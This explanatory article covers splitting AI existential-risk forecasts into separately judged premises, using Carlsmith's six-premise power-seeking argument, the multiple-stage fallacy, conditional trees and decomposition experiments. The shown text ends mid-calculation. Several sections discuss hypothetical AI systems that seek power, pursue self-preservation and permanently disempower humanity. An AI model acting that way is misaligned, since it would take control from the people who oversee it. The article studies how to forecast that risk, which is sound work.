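# Splitting AI forecasts into premises judged by separate specialists

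## What it means to split a forecast into premises

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often rest on a chain of claims: AI systems will reach some level of ability, firms will find it worthwhile to deploy them, safety methods will fall short, governments will react too late, and a large consequence will follow. Splitting such a forecast into premises means stating each claim so that someone can judge it separately, collecting a probability for each, and computing the probability of the conclusion from them. The result is called a decomposed estimate, as opposed to a holistic estimate, which someone makes by assigning a probability directly to the conclusion.

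The best-known holistic estimates in the field are of p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. These numbers don't show why people disagree, since two people at 1% and 50% may differ about the technology, about politics, or about what counts as doom. The same paper also divides p(doom) into four components, but it picks illustrative values for them to match totals the experts had already announced, rather than estimating the components first and calculating the totals from them.

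One reason to split a forecast is that its premises can span several subjects. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed the questions behind a forecast of when AI might transform the world and the fields each one touches. For example, comparing AI models with brains requires knowledge of AI and neuroscience, and judging the odds of explosive growth requires growth economics and economic history. He concluded that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on the whole forecast.

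Elijah Millgram's book *The Great Endarkenment* describes practical arguments as "draped" across fields. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, recounts Millgram's example of a recommendation about shielding for nuclear reactors, with premises from particle physics, inferences from chemistry and a conclusion in nuclear engineering. No single person controls every step. Every argument also has possible defeaters, facts that would overturn it, and people lose the ability to notice a defeater when it lies in someone else's field. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes the resulting trust as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. Hardwig argues that B's belief can be rational even if B cannot gather A's evidence, assess it or follow it. But B can check A only by asking other experts, whom B must also trust.

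Nguyen is more hopeful about checking. Outsiders can trust aeronautical engineering because planes rarely crash, and they can extend some of that trust to the sciences it draws on. A forecast of what AI will have done decades from now cannot yet be tested this way, so a reviewer competent in one part of the argument tends to accept or dismiss the other parts on trust.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning and found that their opinions clustered into two sets. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and each held matching views on technical questions, priorities and how fast to build. Many respondents were unfamiliar with the arguments they accepted or rejected. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence"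 or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which does not fit the detailed breakdown.) The safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Views can also cluster for good reason. Someone who thinks that AI systems will have no goals of their own can reasonably conclude that people can switch them off.

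Length adds to the difficulty. Muehlhauser's *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022) puts Open Philanthropy's series on when transformative AI might arrive at about 1,185 pages, and lists breaking up large, vague questions among the main skills such work requires.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made an unusually explicit argument of this type. Carlsmith asked how likely it is that AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and accurately model what gaining power over people would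 let them do. Each premise after the first assumes all the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. Carlsmith took this from a personal forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and by expert opinion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. The doubt comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do the same work.
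3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%. Developers select systems by measured behaviour and do not directly control their objectives. Against that, testing may expose the bad ones, and fifty years is a long time to make progress.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. Smaller failures should give warning first, and firms have every reason to avoid large ones, but Carlsmith expects the less careful actors to go ahead.
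5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, a long way from losing control of the world.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%. Carlsmith admits to not having thought about this one very much.

Together the figures give about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six premises, so it doesn't show which premise's probability changed.

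### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A probability for an event that can happen only once expresses a degree of belief. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that Carlsmith's reviewers filled in, illustrates this with a choice between bets. If a person would rather bet on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on the event happening, with a $10,000 prize either way, that person thinks the event is less than 10% likely.

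A conditional probability is the probability of one claim assuming that another is true. Suppose the chance of rain on the day of a match is 30%, and the organisers cancel 50% of matches when it rains and 2% when it does not. The probability of cancellation given rain is 50%, while the overall probability of cancellation is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 16.4%. The probability that it rains and the match is cancelled is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. Multiplying 30% by the overall 16.4% instead would give 4.9%, about a third of the right answer.

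The chain rule extends this to any number of claims:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises in order gives running products of 0.65, 0.52, 0.208, 0.135, 0.054 and finally 0.051. The multiplication rule is exact, so any error lies in the inputs. The most common mistake is the one in the match example. A reviewer who doubts that anyone will build APS systems may count that doubt twice by also lowering the figure for premise 5, which is already conditional on APS systems existing.

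Some guidance on splitting forecasts asks for more independence between premises than the chain rule requires. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for language models that describes a good decomposition as one into "independent (or semi-independent) factual components" that together determine the answer. Independent parts are convenient because a judge can ignore the other parts. Carlsmith's premises are far from independent, but the chain rule still holds for them if every judge sticks to the stated assumptions.

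The rule also holds however the argument is divided into premises. In an appendix, Carlsmith recut the argument into three premises: APS systems are possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%. The 35% is lower than the earlier 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives. Strong incentives have an 80% chance, so those cases contribute 32 of the 35 points (80% × 40%). The remaining 3 points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, which implies a probability of 15% in those cases, a figure Carlsmith never stated. Anyone who finds 15% absurd has a reason to revise at least one of the other figures.

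The product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises come true. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power, for example, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't meet all six premises. If the premise probabilities are right, the product is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI.

### Calibration, the Brier score and distributions

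A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about twenty of every hundred events given a 20% chance occur. Knowing a subject does not guarantee good calibration. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being well calibrated or good at thinking about broad trends. Karnofsky compares relying only on AI researchers for AI forecasts to relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change.

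Calibration alone is a weak standard. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between days. The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Its expected value is the Brier risk in *Careful Judge* (2026), a paper on decisions that people and AI systems make together. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. A second forecaster, who says 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest and is right about both rates, averages 0.17. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because that forecaster identifies which days are more likely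 to be wet.

Neither measure helps much with Carlsmith's conclusion. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, a forecast of 5% will score 0.0025 and a forecast of 10% will score 0.01, a difference too small to show who reasoned better. The later premises are even harder to score, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. On Carlsmith's figures, there is about a 14% chance that premises 1 to 4 all hold, and so the same chance that a judgment on premise 5 can ever be scored. Evidence about a judge's reliability on such claims has to come from other questions whose answers are already known or will be known early.

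Carlsmith's six figures are point estimates, or single numbers, whereas a distribution spreads probability over a range of possible values. "Transformative AI will arrive in 2060" is a point estimate. Karnofsky gave a distribution, with more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, which leaves about a third for later dates or never. A probability can also have a range around it. Two specialists may both put premise 5 at 40%, one after years of study and the other expecting that a month's reading could move the figure to 10% or 70%. Carlsmith's total was 5%, but it ran from about 0.1% to about 40% when he put low-end and high-end values into the premises, and his central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

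### Who judges which premise

The term "expert review" covers two different procedures. In a whole-chain review, every reviewer judges every premise. Open Philanthropy reviewed Carlsmith's report this way, asking each reviewer for a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and then for an overall probability. In a divided review, each premise goes only to specialists in its subject. An economist might judge the incentives in premise 2, a machine learning researcher the technical difficulty in premise 3, and a moral philosopher the question in premise 6 of what makes disempowerment a catastrophe.

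In whole-chain review, each reviewer judges every premise and keeps track of all the conditions. Multiplying a reviewer's answers gives their overall probability (0.4% on one returned form), and comparing forms shows which premise drives a disagreement. But most of the answers come from people outside the relevant field, so the method gathers many opinions without solving the problem of trust. Open Philanthropy also asked its reviewers to read Carlsmith's report, including his own estimates, before answering, which may have pulled their answers towards his.

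Open Philanthropy's research on AI timelines, as Karnofsky describes it, comes closer to a divided review. Machine learning researchers reviewed the report that estimates the cost of training a model as big as a human brain, economists reviewed the one on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability reviewed the one that forecasts AI from little more than how long people have been trying to build it. The report on the brain's computing power predated the formal review process, but drew on more than twenty conversations with experts. However, the specialists criticised whole reports and did not give probabilities for individual premises, and Karnofsky formed the overall forecast himself.

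Dividing the premises among a fixed number of reviewers leaves fewer answers for each one. Twelve people who each judge all six premises give twelve answers per premise, while twelve people divided evenly give two, so a single eccentric specialist can change the result a lot. The wording of the conditions also matters more. The economist on premise 2 has to assume premise 1 in the same sense that the machine learning researcher judged it, and no reviewer sees both answers unless someone arranges it. Nguyen describes this kind of trade-off more generally. People can manage knowledge they do not understand by sealing fields off and supervising the connections between them, but they give up understanding the whole argument for themselves.

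Three established methods supply parts of the procedure. Argument mapping draws the claims as a diagram, so that judges can see which premises support the conclusion on their own, which support it only together, and where an objection applies. The Delphi method collects anonymous judgments over several rounds and shows members the group's answers and reasons between rounds, so that people can revise their judgments without deferring to the most senior member. Structured expert elicitation adds rules for drawing out each expert's uncertainty along with a best guess, and for combining the experts' answers. Some versions weight the experts by their scores on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will.

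## Choosing the premises

The choice of premises can determine much of a forecast before any specialist judges them. Suppose an author divides a forecast into ten premises, and the reviewers never go above 80% on any of them because they don't want to look overconfident. However well they know their subjects, the highest overall probability they can reach is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If every premise deserved 95%, the correct overall probability would be about 60%. With only three premises, the same 80% cap would allow up to 51%.

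### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: an early free-for-all, a period of heavier scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces his explanation of the 2% figure. Silver assumed a 50% chance at each stage, and six halves multiplied together make 1.6%.

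By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver had given each of the two remaining stages a 50% chance, which would have made it 25%. Yudkowsky made Silver's forecast his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and arrives at a small number. He describes three errors behind the fallacy.

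The most serious mistake is to use unconditional probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. Silver was pessimistic about Trump's chances mainly because he thought party leaders would go to great lengths to stop a candidate they saw as unreliable and unelectable. But if Trump had already come through four stages, that would be strong evidence that the party could not stop him or would not try, and his chances in the last two should have been well above 50%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates, and never imagined how he would see Trump after four victories.

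Knowing the rule doesn't fully solve this problem, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Jeff Kaufman had estimated its chance of success from about thirty separate figures, which implied roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The commenter argued that if they did go well, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. A careful judge would have to look for explanations like this behind every figure.

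People also drop conditions when they retell an argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's six premises as unconditional claims and acknowledges this in a footnote. That is harmless in a paper about one idea behind the premises, but it would cause errors in a questionnaire. Carlsmith gives premise 5, the full disempowerment of humanity, a 40% probability if the earlier premises hold, which makes it about 5% without that condition. A reviewer who entered 5% and then multiplied the six probabilities would get 0.6% for the whole argument instead of 5%.

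The second error Yudkowsky identifies is reluctance to give extreme probabilities. To match the market, Silver would have needed something like 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, which can sound rash to people who have read about overconfidence. A sceptic who wants a low overall probability can exploit this reluctance by adding stages.

The third error is to overlook routes to the conclusion that skip a stage. Yudkowsky does not think this error mattered much in Silver's case, but it matters whenever an author treats a list of steps as the only route. Experiments with incomplete lists of causes suggest that people underestimate how much a list leaves out.

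The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low figure in August 2015 might have been reasonable. The comparison between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, but the market price reflected months of news, including how convincingly Trump had passed the first four stages. A forecaster in August had to average over all the ways he might have passed them.

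Silver later said that 2% or 5% had been a mistake and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, as quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. Raising the probability of each of the six stages from 50% to about 70% increases the total more than sevenfold, to 12%, and Silver had no data precise enough to choose between the two. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with Silver's admission that no real statistical model lay behind the early odds. Silver was also slow to revise them. According to Morris (2016), his figure was still only 12% or 13% in January 2016.

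### Replies to the fallacy

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not use this style of reasoning at all. The three errors he identified don't justify going that far, because each concerns the inputs or the list of stages, and the chain rule is valid. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his cryonics figures were already conditional, as a footnote to his original post had said. For example, he thought simulating a revived brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He saw no other route to revival that was likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is hard to update fully on an imagined surprise, and that the many "other" categories in an early version of his list together gave a 75% chance of failure.

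Kaufman's evidence for the method is that businesses estimate conversion rates by working out what share of visitors gets past each stage on the way to a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison is limited because a business can measure the share of visitors who get from one stage to the next, so its figures are conditional from the start, while Silver and Carlsmith had to guess theirs. Kaufman asked for more examples of success and failure, because two disputed cases could not show whether the method usually helps. On Kaufman's Facebook page, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

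Leaving a claim whole can also hide how much must be true. Thorstad shows this with instrumental convergence, a term people often use to mean three different claims at once. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger one is that such agents will seek power. An argument for catastrophe needs the strongest, that they will seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A specialist asked only whether instrumental convergence is true might agree with the weakest claim, and the organisers might count the answer as support for the strongest.

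An author can also inflate the probability of a conclusion by listing many routes to it and combining their probabilities. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 2%, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If reviewers give each route 10% because anything lower feels dismissive, the combined probability rises to 65%. Authors seldom write out this calculation. More often they call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and readers infer a high probability.

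### Steps to catastrophe or steps to safety

Carlsmith's argument lists what must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought it should instead list what must happen for humanity to survive. Soares argued that survival requires many things to go right, and that a failure at any of them can lead to catastrophe.

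Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made a related objection. Strategy board game players often think about win conditions, positions from which they are fairly sure of victory, and Lifland suggested thinking about AI in the same way. Carlsmith's list leads readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, but the harder question is whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys one that would. If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Very high probabilities for some premises may therefore be correct, but reviewers find them hard to reason about and uncomfortable to write down.

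Framing the premises as steps to catastrophe or as conditions for avoiding it can make a large difference to the forecast, even though the probabilities of the two outcomes should add up to 100%. A judge who gives 70% to each of five steps to catastrophe gets a 17% chance of catastrophe. If the same judge lists five conditions for avoiding it and gives each 70%, the chance of avoiding it is 17%, and the chance of catastrophe is 83%. Asking for both versions would at least expose the inconsistency.

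Carlsmith agreed that it matters how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that his report could have stressed this more. But he thought a broader sense of "win states" would bring in too much, including people misusing well-behaved AI, mediocre futures without catastrophe, and risks unrelated to AI. He had already put the argument in both positive and negative forms in the appendix with his three-premise version.

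Carlsmith also defended his list of premises in the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He argued that premises 4 to 6 would be true in almost any catastrophe of the kind he had in mind, so the routes he had missed would mostly be ones where premise 2 or 3 fails. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy them by accident. He doubted that such routes make up more than about half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most roughly double his 5% estimate.

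Carlsmith expected critics with much higher totals to disagree mainly with his probabilities for the premises, and Soares's estimates support this. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, for a total of 77%. He thought even these were a little low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Both men multiplied three probabilities, so the number of premises cannot explain the fifteenfold gap between their totals. The wording of the premises may explain some of it, because Soares said he was using his own, broader idea of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's definition.

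### When an extra step raises reliability

If every step adds a chance of error, consulting a specialist seems to make matters worse, because the specialist might be wrong too. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, argues that this reasoning uses the wrong rule. Multiplication is right when the conclusion is itself the claim that all the steps are true. When the steps are only a way of reaching a conclusion that could be true anyway, the right rule is that of total probability:

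P(conclusion) = P(conclusion given step) × P(step) + P(conclusion given no step) × P(no step)

Roush's example is a driver whose mechanic says that the car needs a new battery. The driver is 80% sure that the mechanic is right 90% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 72%. But the car may still need a battery if the driver has misjudged the mechanic. Roush puts the chance at 50% in that case if the driver has no other information, which adds 0.2 × 0.5, or ten points, for a total of 82%. If the driver also knows that the mechanic's accuracy is between 85% and 95% even if it isn't 90%, the total is between 89% and 91%, which is higher than the driver's 80% confidence in the 90% figure.

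A check can also replace a doubtful step. If fifteen people handle a painting on its way to auction, and each is 99% reliable, multiplying those probabilities gives only an 86% chance that the painting on sale is the original. A buyer who hires an expert to inspect the painting no longer has to rely on that chain. Similarly, replacing one large, risky inference with several small, safe ones can make an argument more reliable even though it is longer.

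Roush does not claim that more steps always help. When children play at passing a whispered message down a line, an extra player only adds errors, because nobody in the line has separate access to the original. A second check helps when it can catch mistakes the first missed, which is why people check a calculation in reverse order or hand it to someone else.

Multiplying is the right way to get Carlsmith's 5%, because that figure covers only the cases where all six premises are true. If a specialist judges premise 3, their figure replaces Carlsmith's for that premise instead of adding a seventh factor to the product, so the total may go up or down.

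### Conditional trees

An author can also choose premises by asking people which future events would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this at the Forecasting Research Institute for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. A conditional tree splits at each event into a branch where it happens and a branch where it does not, and each path ends in a probability for the final question. An event does not have to be necessary for the final outcome, because the branch where it does not happen also leads to probabilities for the final question.

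The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI and existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot if they happened. The interviewee chose the best suggestion, made it more concrete, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. The interviewer then repeated the process for two later dates.

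Most of the suggestions were too vague to settle later, so a team of writers turned them into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will restrict people's lives on a large scale in any of several ways, such as preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters screened the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a shorter set, and the forecasters gave detailed answers to 13 of the 75, with instructions to spend about 20 minutes on each. For each question, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The survey software rejected answers that made extinction together with the event more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. Forecasters often gave such answers at first, so even people with excellent records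 find conditional probabilities difficult.

From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. Write *c* for the event, *U* for extinction, *p* for the forecaster's current probability of *U*, and *q* for a revised one. The distance between *q* and *p* is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

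D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

A forecaster who already thinks extinction very unlikely can never score high on this measure. The researchers therefore divided the score by the most that the forecaster could learn, which is the value of a question that would settle the matter: −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability of extinction.

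On the question about restricted lives, for example, one forecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and of the event at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened.

1. The event accounts for 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005 of the forecaster's total risk of 0.001. If it doesn't happen, the risk falls to 0.0005/0.995, or about 0.05%.
2. The distance from 0.1% up to 10% is 0.367, and the distance from 0.1% down to 0.05% is 0.00015.
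3. The value of information is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
4. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question captures 25% of it.

An event that would leave the forecaster's estimate unchanged scores zero, however likely or important it is.

The researchers also had the forecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average (p = .025; chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in forty). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they scored eleven times higher, but there were so few answers that the gap could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

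The sample is small enough that one forecaster can change the results a lot. The question about restricted lives ranked first among the 2030 questions, with an average of 3.55% of the maximum, but most of that came from the forecaster in the worked example, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the average for the interview questions resolving by 2030 falls by about a third, though they remain well ahead of the platforms' questions. The platforms' questions were also easy to beat, since nobody had written them to be informative about extinction.

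All eight forecasters were sceptical about the risk, with an average estimate of 0.25%. The researchers also surveyed eleven experts who were worried about it, with an average estimate of 17%, and these experts found different questions informative. Their top question was whether the world will still lack an AI system in 2070 that is both generally capable and, by several tests, reliably does what people intend. It scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the forecasters. Each expert answered only a few questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but premises chosen to suit one group could easily miss what matters most to the other. By default, the interviewers asked for events that would raise the risk, which also framed the choice of questions.

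The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. Nobody can check whether they do until the first questions resolve in 2030, and even then they could change their minds in the wrong direction. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

In a final exercise, seven of the forecasters judged all sixteen combinations of four high-scoring events. On average, their estimate of the risk of extinction would be about eleven times higher if all four happened, and would fall to about a third if none did. Their starting estimates had also risen since the main survey some months earlier, because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether news about AI or thinking through the combinations had caused the increase.

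## Experiments on whether splitting improves accuracy

Kaufman defended the practice of multiplying stages and asked for more examples of its success and failure. Psychologists had been running controlled comparisons since the 1970s. They usually divide volunteers at random, ask one group for the answer directly and the other for its parts, calculate the second group's answer from those parts, and see which group comes closer to the known answer.

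### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 business students on up to five quantities. For example, half the students estimated directly how many Americans had dropped out of high school in 1969. The other half estimated the US population, the percentage of it in education, the percentage of those who were in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out. The researchers scored each answer by its ratio to the true value, so an answer of double or half the true value scored 2.

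The students who answered in parts did significantly better than those who answered directly in nine of 13 comparisons, and worse in only one. Splitting helped most on the questions students knew least about. On the number of American families, both groups were typically out by a factor of about 1.3. On the number of pounds of tobacco grown, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the answers built from parts. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren had sent in for a radio contest. In one set of classes, splitting it reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too large for the estimate to be useful.

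The researchers wrote the splits themselves, choosing parts that people would know something about. In a side test, 11 students who made their own splits did worse on both questions than 11 who received ready-made ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, narrowed the claim: they expected splitting to help only when a quantity is both very large and unfamiliar, because people have little feel for millions and billions. They cite as an example a misprint in the 1975 paper, which gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Later papers repeated the figure, and nobody questioned it.

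They first reanalysed the 1975 results along with a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. Splitting reduced the error on all nine quantities that were large and uncertain. For the six of these nine that came from the 1988 study, the typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. Splitting made no overall difference on six other quantities, and it slightly increased the typical error on the five of them from the 1988 study.

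In a new experiment, 280 people recruited through a University of Oregon newspaper made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The table gives the average error as a ratio to the truth, so 1 would be perfect.

| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
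| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year (pairs) | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year (pairs) | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest (bushels) | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

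Splitting helped on five of the six large quantities, though the gains on shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall gain on these six as about twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

Splitting made the answers worse for three of the four small quantities, most of all for Argentine immigration. That split included the US population, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of two, and people disagreed about each part as widely as about the total. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that, for splitting to help, the parts must be easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts must not be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

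Splitting did not make people more likely to get close to the truth. Participants who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the true value, and 10.9% did. Those who answered in parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% did. Their confidence was slightly more realistic, but the main benefit of splitting was that it helped people avoid very large errors.

The same paper briefly describes two other experiments from 1993. Hora, Dodd and Hora found that splitting gave more accurate estimates of three quantities of at least eight digits, including the 1986 sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin gave participants the US population instead of asking them to estimate it, and the participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

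The dropout question has the same structure as Carlsmith's argument. Each percentage applies to the group left by the previous one, just as each of his premises assumes the earlier ones. But the splits helped largely by replacing numbers in the millions with percentages, and a forecaster judging a probability is already working with a percentage. The nearest equivalent to a number in the millions would be a tiny probability, such as one in ten million. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate such numbers but did not test any, and Carlsmith's 5% is far larger.

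The participants could also draw on everyday experience of things like how much a smoker smokes, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems disempowering humanity. In both experiments one person answered all the parts of a question, so neither directly tested giving each part to a specialist, which MacGregor and Armstrong mention as a possibility for future work.

### Estimating probabilities

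Two studies tested probabilities, and their results conflict. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration*, asked 36 people to forecast real events. Participants gave direct probabilities for compound events, in which several things must happen, and separate and conditional probabilities for the parts. Forecasts combined from the parts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. Of the older experiments, this is the closest to a chain of premises, but with 36 untrained people it could have missed a modest gain. Twenty-nine of the 36 were better calibrated giving probabilities than giving odds, which is a reason to ask reviewers for percentages.

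Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher had more success in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, graduate business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. For the indirect method, they judged how likely the related event was, and how likely the answer was if the event was true and if it was false. The researchers combined these three figures with the rule of total probability, which Roush applied to the car mechanic. The combined answers were more accurate on a quadratic score, a type of score that includes the Brier score. They were also more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again.

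Kleinmuntz and colleagues think that combining the figures reduced random error and made the answers less extreme. Both effects depend on averaging, and the rule of total probability averages two conditional judgments. A chain of premises multiplies its parts instead, so the improvement may not carry over to chains.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how the random error in a combined estimate depends on its parts. Random error here is the variation in one person's answers to the same question on different days.

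Suppose a judge's settled view is that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, but any single answer typically strays from that view by 5 percentage points. Now ask for the parts instead. The judge thinks a related event has a 50% chance, and that the claim has a 70% chance if the event happens and 30% if it doesn't. Each of these answers also strays by 5 points, independently of the others. Apart from a negligible term, the variance (the square of the typical error) of the combined answer is:

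0.5² × 5² + 0.5² × 5² + (0.7 − 0.3)² × 5² = 6.25 + 6.25 + 4 = 16.5

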